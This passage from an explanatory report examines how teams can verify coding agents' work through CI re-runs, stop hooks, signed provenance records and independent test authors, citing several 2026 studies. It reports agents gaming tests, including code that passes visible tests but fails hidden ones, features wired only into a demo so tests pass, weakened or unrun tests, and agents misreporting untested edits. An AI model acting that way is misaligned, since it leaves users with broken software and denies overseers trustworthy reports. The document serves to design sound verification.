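Codex comes last in one study and first in the other. It opened about two thirds of the pull requests in the dataset, but only 180 of its runs met Shah and colleagues' criteria, perhaps because many Codex pull requests come from a person's account. Ghaleb also counted cancelled runs, which cannot succeed. Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing an agent, especially since the pull requests date from 2025 or earlier and the models behind these products have changed several times since.

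A failed CI run also doesn't mean that the agent had reported a pass. Neither study recorded what the agent ran on its own machine, so the data can't show what share of changes passed there and then failed in CI. A team would need to know that share to judge how useful a re-run is. One pull request can produce many CI runs, and some fail because of the project's configuration rather than the agent's code.

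Changes that fail in CI are less likely to enter the product. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests, of which projects merged 71.5%. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging, equivalent to a drop in the merge rate from 71.5% to about 68%. The study looked only at the checks on the last commit, so if CI caught a fault and the agent fixed it before the merge, the pull request counted as having passed. The figures therefore leave out the cases where CI was most useful.

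CI failures account for a fairly small share of the published reasons for rejection. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible, and attributed 99 of the rejections to failing builds or tests. Another 228 had received no meaningful human response, and 142 duplicated other work. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which covered only bug fixes, attributed 21 rejections to CI failures, or 6.9% of a sample of 306, according to *VeeReview* (2026). *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded reason for 33.1% of 353 rejections and traced only 35.7% to a clear failure by the agent.

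It is also hard to tell whether the failed check led to the rejection. A project with strict checks may reject more work of every kind, and Ehsani and colleagues' statistical model did not account for differences between projects. Such differences can reverse a result. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared 211,985 pull requests for code that configures servers and networks. Undisclosed agent work was merged 1.6 percentage points more often than human work overall, but 2.1 points less often within the same projects.

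Merged code can still be wrong. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. The odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Half of the fixes made in those 30 days came in the first week. The faults had reached the main version despite any checks the projects ran before merging.

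## Can a gate accept a result from the agent's machine without a second run?

A gate can accept a result without a second run if the team trusts something other than the agent's closing message. The harness can run the checks itself, a signed record can carry the result to the gate, the gate can reuse an earlier result, or a developer can vouch for the work.

### Checks that the harness runs

With a stop hook, the harness runs the team's script whenever the agent tries to finish, so testing is no longer up to the model. Spotify uses a stop hook this way. Hamdi and colleagues found 15 untested edits. A stop hook would have run the final version of each, and the model could not have misreported the result.

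According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, if a hook can't start, crashes or times out, Claude Code normally lets the action go ahead. The "onFailure" setting can reverse this. A gate should therefore look for a recorded pass, since a missing block may only mean that the hook failed. The limit of eight consecutive blocks is less of a problem than it seems, because the count resets whenever the agent calls a tool.

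A stop hook that runs a slow test suite keeps the agent waiting. Claude Code can run the hook in the background while the agent continues, but then the hook can't block anything. A team can define the hook in the project's settings file, but that file is among those the agent works on. Administrators can instead define hooks in managed settings, which project settings can't disable.

A strict hook would also reject working code, since many *FeatureArc* stages that ended on a failing test were correct. The script can avoid some of these rejections by running the same tests on the original code first and blocking only on new failures.

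Claude Code offers a looser alternative, the "/goal" command. The user types a completion condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", and after each turn a small, fast model classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible to meet. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, this evaluator receives the condition and the conversation so far, but runs no commands and reads no files. It can evaluate the example condition only because the agent runs the tests and their output appears in the conversation.

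A third mechanism, the agent hook, starts a second agent that can inspect the files for up to 50 turns before deciding. Anthropic calls agent hooks experimental and, for production, recommends hooks that run a command.

| Mechanism | What decides | Basis of the decision | Late edit in the payment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion condition | A small model | The conversation | Exposed only if the model notices that the edit came after the last test |
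| Agent hook | A second agent | The files it reads and any tests it runs | Exposed if it runs the payment test |
| Command hook | The team's script | The exit code of a new test run | Exposed |

*Verify*, from the online guide Agentic Software Engineering, recommends asking an agent for evidence, such as its test output, because checking evidence is quicker than running the verification again. It is quicker, but the evaluator then depends on what the agent chose to run and when. Advani's judging models also worked from the record of a run, and they did not reliably catch false claims. A completion condition helps keep an agent at work, but a gate shouldn't treat the evaluator's verdict as a test result.

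Even a command hook runs in the environment the agent has altered. It also tests the files on the agent's disk, which may differ from those in the commit.

### What a record has to tie together

A gate on another machine receives the hook's exit code only if something sends it there. One simple way is for Claude Code to export the session transcript to the organisation's monitoring system, where, as Anthropic points out, an auditor can read it later. A stricter way is to send a provenance record, which is a signed statement of which system ran which command on which version of the code, and with what result.

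| Item in the record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Commit | The pass may belong to the version before the late edit |
| Installed libraries | A library that only the agent's machine has stays hidden |
| Tool versions | Another version of the compiler or test program may give another result |
| Command | The agent may have run one test file instead of the whole suite |
| Result, including the tests that ran | An exit code of zero looks the same for 200 passing tests and for none |
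| Identity of the runner | The gate can't tell whether CI, the harness or the model produced the record |

All six items have to describe the same run. If the harness tests the files before committing them and a file changes in between, the committed code is not the code that was tested. To avoid this, the harness can commit the work first, copy that commit into an empty folder and run the tests there. This also exposes a file that the agent forgot to commit.

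Standard formats exist for most of these items. The in-toto project provides a format for attestations, which are verifiable claims about how software is produced. Each attestation identifies its subject by a digest, a short code that is computed from the subject's content and changes if the content changes. In-toto's test-result format has fields for the overall result, the configuration and the names of the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed.

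A second project, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), covers provenance, which SLSA's *Tracks* defines as a description of what entity built a piece of software, by what process and from what inputs. SLSA's provenance format has fields for the build type, build parameters, dependencies and builder.

No single program has all of this information. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a guide to the build tool Bazel, describes a full record as one that combines data from several systems. Bazel has the data on the planned work and its results, the storage system holds the finished files and their digests, and CI supplies the identity of the builder. On an agent's machine, the harness would have to combine the data.

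With such a record, the gate doesn't need to run the tests. It checks the signature, compares the digest with the commit about to merge and the command with the one the team requires, confirms that the runner is on a list of accepted runners, and reads the result. SLSA also has a format for the gate's own verdict, which shows the verifier, the policy it applied, the records it used and whether the software passed.

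### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key issued the record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the runner was in a sound state. On that point, according to an earlier version of SLSA's provenance format, there is "no option but to trust the builder".

The harness on the agent's machine can sign a record with the correct commit, command and result for the payment test, even though the code fails on any other machine because the agent installed a library that isn't in the project's dependency list. If the record includes every library on the agent's machine, the gate can compare it with the project's list and find the missing library without running anything. This doesn't work if the harness merely copied the project's list into the record, because the library would be missing from both.

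SLSA's *Build* defines four levels for how far to trust a runner. The levels apply to building software packages, so using them for test results is an analogy.

- **Level 0** has no requirements. SLSA intends it for development and test builds on a single machine, such as unit tests, which is where an agent's own checks belong.
- **Level 1** requires a provenance record, which may be unsigned. It helps to prevent mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the main repository, but SLSA describes it as trivial to forge.
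- **Level 2** requires a hosted platform that generates and signs the record itself. According to SLSA, this deters people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs.
- **Level 3** requires the platform to keep runs from influencing one another and to keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps.

Level 1 addresses many of the failures in the experiments. When agents failed, they mostly tested an old version, ran too few checks or pushed to the wrong branch, and an accurate record from the harness would reveal all of these. A signature also protects against a forged or altered record, but only if the agent's commands can't use the key.

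Level 3 is hard to reach on the agent's machine. By the time the final tests run, the agent may have spent hours installing libraries, changing settings and starting services there. To keep those changes from affecting the result, the harness would have to go through the same steps as a CI run, so the team would save little by avoiding one.

### Reusing an earlier result

Build tools such as Bazel avoid repeated work by caching results. Before running a test, the build tool computes a digest of the test's inputs: the code it uses, libraries, tools, command and declared settings. If the cache already has a result for that digest, the build tool returns it without running the test.

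A second run is redundant if the digest covers everything that can affect the result and the test always gives the same result for the same inputs. The late edit is then harmless because it changes the digest, so the tool has to run the payment test again. Merging with the current main version works the same way. If another programmer has changed only the search page and the payment test doesn't use it, the old result still holds.

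The first condition fails when a test has a hidden input, meaning something that affects the result but isn't in the digest. Common ones are:

- a library or program installed on the machine but not declared
- the contents of a database or the reply of an outside service
- the date, time zone or language setting
- files left behind by an earlier test
- the processor, the memory or the number of tests running at once

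VirtusLab describes Bazel's records as evidence "about the work Bazel modeled", which by definition excludes hidden inputs. The cache can't reveal a hidden input either, because the digest is the same whether or not the machine has the undeclared library. Only a run on another machine can show the difference, which is a reason to repeat at least a sample of the runs.

Keeping the environment constant removes many hidden inputs. *Ubik devlog 2*, a programmer's personal post, recommends using fewer dependencies, fixing their versions and working inside Docker or Nix, two tools that recreate an environment from a written description. The post argues that if software behaves the same in different environments, "your machine is as good as any". It makes an exception for projects that need hardware or systems a local machine can't imitate. The argument is sound if the environment stays as described,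 but an agent with permission to install software can change it during the session.

Flaky tests break the second condition. Suppose a fault makes a test fail in 30% of runs, and the runs are independent. One run misses the fault 70% of the time, and two runs both miss it 49% of the time. A gate that accepts a cached pass skips the second run, so the chance of missing the fault stays at 70%. If the agent can run the test up to three times until it passes, and the cache keeps only the pass, that chance rises to 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The cache should therefore keep the failures too.

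If agents' machines can add results to the cache, a cached pass is no more trustworthy than any other result from those machines. When only CI can add results, the gate never has to rely on a machine that an agent has altered, and both agents and later CI runs can reuse the results.

### When developers sign off on their own tests

Some teams have dropped the second run for code written by people. Hansson (2024), who co-owns the software company 37signals and created the web framework Ruby on Rails, announced in *We're moving continuous integration back to developer machines* that the company would stop using remote CI. The checks for its email service, HEY, took about five and a half minutes on the remote system and less than half that on his own computer. They covered about 55,000 lines of Ruby code with about 5,000 test cases and roughly 300 more tests of the whole system.

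One reason was speed and the other was simplicity, since a company has to either maintain a remote system itself or pay a lot for someone else's. Hansson didn't expect companies like Shopify or GitHub to run all their tests locally soon, but he thought nearly all web applications were closer in size to HEY.

The most common objection was that code can work on one machine and fail on others. Hansson, in *Magic machines* (2024), replied that a remote CI machine is just another computer and can have undeclared dependencies too. But he also saw an advantage in running the tests on several machines, because this uncovers such dependencies. That supports a second run, though not necessarily on a CI service. At a company like 37signals, the second run may be on the machine of the next colleague who runs the tests, and by then the fault could already be in the main version.

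Rails 8.1 has a built-in command, "bin/ci", that runs a project's list of checks on the developer's machine. In *Reducing Feedback Latency with Local CI for Developers and AI Agents*, Deep (2026), an engineer at the payments company Modern Treasury, describes using it for both developers and agents. Agents there already ran the tests, but their code still failed in CI because of a missing generated file, a linter rule or a licence check. With nearly every check available locally, an agent could keep working until all of them passed. The full list took too long to run for the company's largest application, so developers and agents ran only the relevant groups of checks.

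Modern Treasury kept its remote CI as a safety layer. Most of its remote steps now call the same "bin/ci" command, so the local and remote checks are less likely to differ. Deep reports that remote CI failures fell to almost zero for developers who had run the relevant checks first, but he gives no counts. He also warns that local machines rarely match servers exactly and that local sign-off can raise security and compliance problems.

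The arguments about speed and simplicity also apply to agents, since an agent works faster when it doesn't have to wait for a remote system. But an agent's sign-off is harder to trust than a colleague's. A developer who vouches for untested code may have to explain it to the team, and SLSA's second level depends on people having something to lose. An agent has no job to lose, and a new session may have no record of the last one's mistakes. An agent's past work is also a less reliable guide than a colleague's, because the model behind the product can change from month to month.

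Most of the failures in the experiments look like mistakes, though, and accountability does little to prevent those. Fear of dismissal doesn't help a developer notice an undeclared library, which is why teams ran CI on the work of accountable people too. The agent's lack of accountability matters most when the gate has only the agent's statement, and less when the harness recorded the run.

A developer can also take responsibility for an agent's work by fetching its commit and running "bin/ci" on their own computer before signing off. This is an independent re-run without a CI service, provided the agent worked on a different computer. Otherwise, any library the agent installed but didn't declare is also available to the developer's run, which could miss the undeclared dependency.

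## Does it matter who writes the checks?

When CI reruns the agent's payment test on a clean machine, the result no longer depends on the agent's machine or its report, but it still depends on what the agent thought to test. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe three ways an agent's own tests can pass without showing that the code is right. A second run catches none of them because it uses the same tests.

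The online shop could run into all three problems. The agent could aim only to pass the payment test and deliver code that does little else the shop asked for. It could misread "charged only once" and make the same mistake in both the code and the test. Or it could write correct code but test only part of it, so a later change could break the rest unnoticed. Hiding some tests from the agent helps with the first problem. Someone else has to read the request to catch a misreading, and untested behaviour needs more tests, whoever writes them.

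### Tests as the target

An agent that works until its tests pass can stop at code that passes them but doesn't do what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between passing tests and doing what the user wanted on 30 programming tasks. They ranged in size from a parser for a common data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000.

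For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. The researchers then scored the program with hidden tests that combined the same features. In the database task, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may ask for all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference program for each task passes both sets of tests. The benchmark's main measure is a simple difference:

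gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but the gap grew with task size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

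A typical failure was a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It handled each feature separately, so the code that grouped rows couldn't find the columns of a joined table. Deliberate shortcuts were rare. In the most extreme case, an agent delivered a "compiler" that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had built a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that managed the run discarded it because the other program passed more of the visible tests.

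Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as "reward hacking", in which the agent games the measure of success. That seems too strong, because a gap could also arise from combining features being harder than building each one. When they added visible tests of combinations, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent could do the work once the tests covered it. The gap on the C compiler task rose by 25 points, and it barely moved on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents found those combinations difficult. The cause matters less for a gate, since the visible tests overstated the program's quality either way. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the models in the study, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, have since had several successors.

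An agent's code can pass visible tests written by an outside author and still fail hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.6 built a C compiler under human supervision, using an established collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed all of them but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. In nearly all the failures, it accepted an invalid program instead of reporting an error, and the established collection doesn't test for that.

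In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied what agents deliver when they can run the tests that will score them. They asked GitHub Copilot's command-line agent to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, as a library that other programs could reuse. The 222 tests operated the table in a browser, which required a small demo application to display it. The researchers ran the task 18 times, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. In six runs the agent had no access to the tests. In the other twelve it could run them and see the names of those that failed, but couldn't read their code.

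Without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries, which passed 148 to 189 of the 222 tests. When the agents had the tests, 11 of the 12 runs produced libraries that passed 221 or 222. In the twelfth run, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

The researchers then examined four features of each library, such as sorting and column resizing. In 7 of the 12 runs with access to the tests, at least one of these features worked only in the demo, and the library's version was missing or unused. To confirm this, they disabled the library's code for column resizing in one such run, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same in a run whose demo used the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

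The 222 tests were valid, since a correct library would have passed them all, but they couldn't show which part of the project produced the results. CI would have reported the same near-perfect score for a library that nobody could use as requested.

The instructions may have made some difference. In half of the 12 runs, the prompt described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Claude Opus 4.7 built a working library in all three of its runs with that prompt. GPT-5.5 moved features into the demo in both runs where it used the tests. With one task and three runs per setting, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

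### Which checks the agent can change

Gorinova and colleagues separate feedback that an agent's system can rewrite, such as its tests, from feedback it can't, such as comments from human reviewers and business results. Tests can belong to either group, depending on whether the team gives the agent access to change them.

| What the agent can do with the test | Example | What a pass can still hide |
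|---|---|---|
| Edit it | The agent's own payment test | A test that the agent weakened to fit the code |
| Read and run it, but not edit it | A test that an engineer has committed and locked | Code that handles only the tested cases |
| Run it, but not read or edit it | The 222 tests of the data table | Features that work only where the test looks |
| None of these | A hidden test that runs after the agent has finished | Behaviour that the hidden test also leaves out |

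Locking the tests takes little effort and prevents an agent from weakening them, but the data-table runs show that it doesn't stop an agent from tailoring its code to them. Hidden tests protect against both, but they give the agent poorer feedback, because the team can't show it a test and keep that test hidden.

Sion and April propose sending back a counterexample that shows the input that caused the failure, what the program did and which requirement it broke, but not the test's code. Each counterexample still reveals one case, so they allow only a limited number of rounds. They also propose that a person approve a list of what the tests must demonstrate before any code exists. Their example for payments is that a retry never creates a second transaction. They haven't tested the list, because in their experiment the test authors worked directly from the specification.

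### When code and tests share a misreading

Hamdi and colleagues found the same error in the code and its check in 71 of 249 failed runs. Having a second agent write the tests may not prevent this if that agent reads the code first. In the shop's code, it would find an identifier for each request and probably test that a repeated identifier produces one charge, which is what the first agent tested.

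In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly existing code influences the checks an agent writes. Their benchmark contains 291 requirements from 13 open-source projects. For each requirement, they gave an agent the written requirement and code that was supposed to meet it. They told the agent to treat the requirement as the standard, but did not tell it whether the code was correct. They then ran the agent's checks on a correct version of the code, at least one other version that also met the requirement, and a version that broke it. They counted the checks as faithful only if the checks gave the right result for every version.

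None of the four agents wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the requirements. When the code they saw was wrong, that share fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, because the checks then accepted the fault or rejected the correct version. The wrong versions were hard to catch because a language model created them and the researchers kept only those that the project's own tests had missed. The researchers' manual review of 50 tasks supported the benchmark's labels for 98% of them.

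The drop is a good reason to have a second author write tests from the request before seeing the code. That author may still misread the request, but if the two authors read it differently, the team knows to ask what the shop meant.

### Tests that check very little

A test usually contains an assertion, a line that compares what the code did with what it should have done. Without one, the test normally fails only if the code crashes. A payment test that sends the same request twice but never counts the charges would pass even if the code charged the customer twice.

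Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, looked for assertions in 86,156 sets of changes to test files from the AIDev pull requests. In 80.2% of them, the agent had added no assertion or only a weak one, such as a check that a result exists. That figure overstates the problem, because a small change to an existing test file may not need a new assertion. Newly created files are a better measure, and the share of them with strong assertions, such as a comparison with an expected value, ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

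A program sorted the changes by searching for typical wording, and it chose the same category as people did in 86.7% of a sample of 384. Its categories are only a rough guide to quality. A simple true-or-false assertion counts as weak even if it checks the right thing, and a comparison counts as strong even if the expected value is wrong. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so current agents may do much better or worse.

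Banik and colleagues found that strong assertions were associated with 1.28 times the odds of merging, after adjusting for differences such as the size of the pull request and the popularity of the project. Before adjustment, projects merged 59.7% of the pull requests that had several kinds of strong assertion and 72.6% of those that had only weak ones, but the pull requests with strong assertions were much larger and came from more popular projects. Banik and colleagues suggest that CI flag new test files that contain no assertions. This check is easy to run and doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the request, though it doesn't show whether an assertion tests the right thing.

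### An experiment with separate test authors

Sion and April directly compared an agent's tests with tests by other authors. They used three small Python services, each with a specification of ten requirements. They wrote the service that stores documents and takes payments. To avoid designing every fault themselves, they had two models from outside the experiment write the others. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote a room-booking service, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote an equipment-loan service.

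The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and a few simple tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, then revised its work for up to five rounds. In four other conditions, a separate session wrote new tests. The researchers then ran every set of tests on 46 faulty versions of the reference programs. Each version contained one small fault that the simple tests missed but hidden tests caught. They ran the experiment five times per service, for 15 runs in total.

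The table gives the results for the five conditions. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. A "blocked" program is a correct one that failed at least one test. The last column shows how many programs were blocked after the researchers fixed a defect in their harness.

| Author of the tests | What the author saw | Faults detected | Extra tokens per run | Correct programs blocked (of 15) | Blocked after correction |
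|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, simple tests and code | 85.1% | None | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification only | 90.6% | 67,400 | 13 | 6 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code | 93.7% | 76,400 | 11 | 6 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 95.4% | 125,900 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, from another provider | Specification first, then code | 85.1% | 69,800 | 4 | 0 |

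Before the experiment, Sion and April registered their main comparison, which was between the builder's tests and tests written by the same model in a fresh context. The fresh session saw the specification first and then the code. Its tests detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's did, the builder's detected one more often, and the other 34 were ties. If the two were equally good, a result this lopsided would be unlikely (*p* = 0.006 after correction for testing two hypotheses).

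The builder mostly understood the specification but didn't test everything it understood. For example, the specification tied each payment identifier to the customer, not the login session. The builder's code did this correctly in every run, but none of its tests covered it. If a later change tied the identifier to the session, a customer who logged in again and retried a payment could be charged twice, and the builder's tests would still pass. The researchers inserted this fault and a similar one. The builder's tests caught neither fault in any of ten attempts, while the fresh session's tests caught them in six.

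On the equipment-loan service, the builder and the three same-model conditions all detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, so the whole advantage comes from two small services.

The tests the fresh session wrote before seeing the code caught most of the faults it detected. Of its 220 detections in five runs on the 46 faults, 27 came only from those tests, 7 only from the tests it added after reading the code, and 186 from both sets.

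Reading the specification without the code also revealed ambiguities. The researchers had deliberately left some points open, such as whether an empty payment identifier is valid. The same model raised that question in three of five runs when it saw only the specification, and in all five when it saw the specification first. The builder never raised it, nor did the session that saw the specification and the code together. In the shop example, a session that hasn't seen the code might ask whether a second press of "Pay" counts as a retry. Asking the shop would then settle the misreading, which no test could do by itself. But no session in the study asked whether an administrator may read every document, which the specification also left open.

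The experiment could not measure how well separate tests catch an agent's real mistakes, because the builder's final program passed every simple and hidden test in all 15 runs. The 46 faults came from edits to the reference programs. They show how well a set of tests would guard against similar mistakes later, which is useful for a project that agents will keep changing. Finding out whether the same tests would have stopped a faulty first version would take harder tasks.

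### Checks that reject correct code

Every program in this experiment was correct, so any block by a gate was a mistake. A gate that required every test from the best-performing session to pass would have blocked 14 of the 15 programs. Six of those blocks came only from the defect in the researchers' harness, which called every test without its arguments, so any test that needed them failed on every program. In one run, the builder worked this out and refused to change its code. With those tests run properly, the gate would still have blocked 8 of the 15.

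Few of the tests were actually wrong, about 0.7% in that condition, but a gate that requires every test to pass needs only one wrong test to block a change. If each test has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a set of 100 contains at least one is

1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

Adding more tests therefore catches more faults but also blocks more correct changes. Here, the builder could dispute a counterexample that contradicted the specification, and no correct program became incorrect because of a wrong test. The wrong tests still took time to deal with, and a person would have had to settle any dispute that remained.

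Agents did much worse in *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where they had to write a program that judges any possible solution to a task. The study gave 19 models 222 tasks, 47 of which involved changing code, and ran their programs on 4,993 valid and invalid solutions. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. On the coding tasks, they accepted an average of 40.2% of the valid solutions.

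GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. If a gate had these rates and the agent were right 90% of the time, then out of 100 changes the gate would block about 9 of the 10 wrong ones and about 29 of the 90 correct ones. About 99% of the changes that passed would be correct, but only about a quarter of the blocked changes would be wrong. This is only an illustration, since the rates cover several kinds of task and the researchers constructed the invalid solutions.

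In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, judging programs that rejected everything caused 88% to 96% of the false rejections. A team can find such programs by running each new check on a solution it knows to be correct before letting the check block code. A new feature may not have a known correct solution yet.

Other judging programs accepted the solution their author had in mind and rejected equally good alternatives. In one task, which asked for a repair to the graphics library Matplotlib, two judging programs ruled out changes to a folder where a legitimate repair might belong, and so rejected all four valid solutions. The agents had tested their judging programs beforehand, but only on repairs elsewhere in the library. The judging programs and their tests shared an error, as an agent's code and its tests can. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures,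 so the cases don't show how common the pattern is.

The agents in *SpecGuardBench* had the same weakness. They caught the faulty version 11 to 22 points more often than they wrote faithful checks, because some checks also enforced things the requirement didn't mention. Sion and April found far fewer wrong tests, probably because their specifications were short and precise and left the test author less to guess. A team that plans to block code that fails a second agent's tests would benefit from writing its requests the same way.

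### How independent is the second author?

Industries that build critical software faced this problem long before coding agents. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence from the developers, according to Sion and April, who adapt the three forms to agents:

- **Technical independence** means that the verifier doesn't share the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. It may also use another model.
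- **Managerial independence** means that the builder's own process doesn't start, configure or stop the verifier.
- **Incentive independence** replaces the financial form. A verifier that earns its reward when changes go through has the same incentive as the builder.

CI that runs the agent's own tests has managerial independence but little technical independence. If the agent starts a separate session with a fresh context to write the tests, the two are technically separate, but the agent decides what that session receives and when it ends. A separate model that only judges finished work, such as Anthropic's evaluator or Spotify's judge, can be independent in all these ways without writing any tests.

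The case for using another model rests on how often two checks miss the same fault:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the two checks fail independently, the last term is the second check's usual miss rate, and two checks that each miss 10% of faults together miss 1%. If they always miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing. Knight and Leveson tested this independence assumption in a well-known experiment with people. According to Sion and April's summary, program versions developed independently still failed in correlated ways.

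Their own data show a similar pattern. Five runs on 46 faults gave 230 chances to detect a fault. The builder's tests missed 34 of them and the best-performing session's tests missed 10. If the misses had been independent, both sets of tests would have missed about 1.5 of the same chances (34 × 10 ÷ 230). They shared at least 5 misses, because both missed one fault in the equipment-loan service in all five runs.

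GPT-5.5, a model from another provider, also missed that fault in every run. It detected an average of 85.1% of the faults, the same as the builder's own tests. There were 13 faults that Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh context detected more often than GPT-5.5 did, and none that GPT-5.5 detected more often.

Using a model from a different provider may still help. GPT-5.5 comes from a different provider, but it may also be worse at writing tests of this kind, and it used little more than half as many tokens as the fresh Claude session. With only one pair of models, the experiment can't separate the effect of provider from the effect of ability. That would take several models of similar ability from each provider, acting as builders and as verifiers. Until then, the evidence supports using a fresh context and a capable model, but it provides little guidance on whether that model should come from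 another company.

### Faults that official tests had missed

Having people write the tests doesn't guarantee good coverage either. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, studied AtCoder, a programming contest site that accepts a contestant's program if it passes hidden official tests. Coding agents received each problem's statement and one accepted solution, and wrote new tests without seeing the official ones or the programs being tested. The researchers ran the new tests on 20,375 accepted programs for 106 problems. The tests written by Codex, running GPT-5.4, exposed faults in 589 of the programs, or 2.9%.

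When a new test fails on an accepted program, either the program or the test may be wrong. The researchers took the expected answer from eight accepted solutions and used a separate program to check that each input was valid under the problem's rules. Codex's tests first produced 729 repeatable failures. A vote among a larger group of accepted solutions overturned 125 of these, and another 15 were only rounding differences. The first verdict was therefore wrong for about 19% of the failures, though 123 of the 125 overturned by the vote came from a single problem.

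Four other agents wrote tests for the same problems. Each of the five found between 514 and 597 faulty programs, and together they found 906. Different agents evidently find partly different faults, which gives some support for using more than one. It isn't clear how much the choice of model contributed, because two of the agents used the same model in different harnesses. The main comparison also doesn't show how many more faults Codex would have found by trying again.

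The official tests were still slightly better overall. When the researchers reran them on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, they caught 93.6%, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests. The official tests also caught 1,136 programs that Codex's tests missed. A team with a good test suite would therefore gain more from adding an agent's tests than from replacing the suite with them.

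A contest problem has an exact statement and many accepted solutions, so the answer most of them give can be taken as correct. The shop has only a one-sentence description of the feature and no earlier version to compare against. If a second agent's test finds two charges after a second press of "Pay", there is no set of accepted solutions to show whether the code or the test is wrong. Someone who knows what the shop meant has to decide.

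## What happens when an agent builds on work that nobody else has checked?

Suppose nobody at the online shop notices that a second press of "Pay" charges the customer twice, and the shop asks the agent to add refunds. The agent reads the existing code, assumes that each purchase has one charge, and writes a refund that returns one charge. The agent's tests pass. A customer who paid twice gets only half the money back, and fixing the payment code later won't correct the refunds the shop has already made.

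In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta measured how such faults accumulate when an agent handles a series of requests without being told whether its work was right.

### Twenty requests in a row

The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The researchers grouped each project's commits in order, ending a group once it changed both the program and its tests. Each group became one request, and the developers' tests became its hidden tests. A language model wrote the request from those tests and the commit messages, without seeing the developers' code.

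An agent starts with the project as it stood before the first request. Its context is reset for each request, but the files stay as the agent left them. When it submits its work, a separate system runs the hidden tests on a copy of the project. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass. A chain of 20 requests counts as complete if the final project passes its original tests and the hidden tests for every request, excluding tests that the developers' own later changes made obsolete.

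The ten agents completed 51% of the chains on average, with a range of 39% to 67%. A chain can count as complete even if the agent failed a request and repaired the fault later. On their first attempts, the agents completed only about 39% of the chains without failing a request or breaking a working test.

The abstract contrasts the 51% with a success rate of 95% on requests taken one at a time. Cuadron and Gupta don't show how they calculated the 95%. The closest figures come from an experiment that gave the ten models single requests on verified code. When the projects' developers had written that code, the models passed 93.2% to 96.5% of requests. Within the chains, the agents passed 66% to 84%. These lower rates count a request as failed as long as a test from an earlier request keeps failing, so one old fault can make many later requests count as failures. The agents introduced a new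 failure in only 8.6% of requests.

The 95% and the 51% also measure different things, because one is a rate per request and the other a rate per chain. If an agent had a 95% chance of success on every request, independently of the others, its chance of getting through 20 requests without a failure would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

That is close to the 39% the agents achieved, so the gap between the two headline figures could look much the same even if earlier faults did not harm later work. A constant failure rate per request predicted each model's share of failure-free chains to within 3 percentage points. Only what happens after the first failure can show that earlier faults harm later work.

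### What an unnoticed fault does to the next request

Claude Opus 5.5, which completed the most chains, passed 96.5% of requests when no earlier request was still failing. It passed 93.6% when one earlier request was still failing, 91.9% when two were, and 78.1% when three or more were. But chains with several failures are often the difficult ones, and failures accumulate towards the end of a chain, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that the earlier faults caused the later ones.

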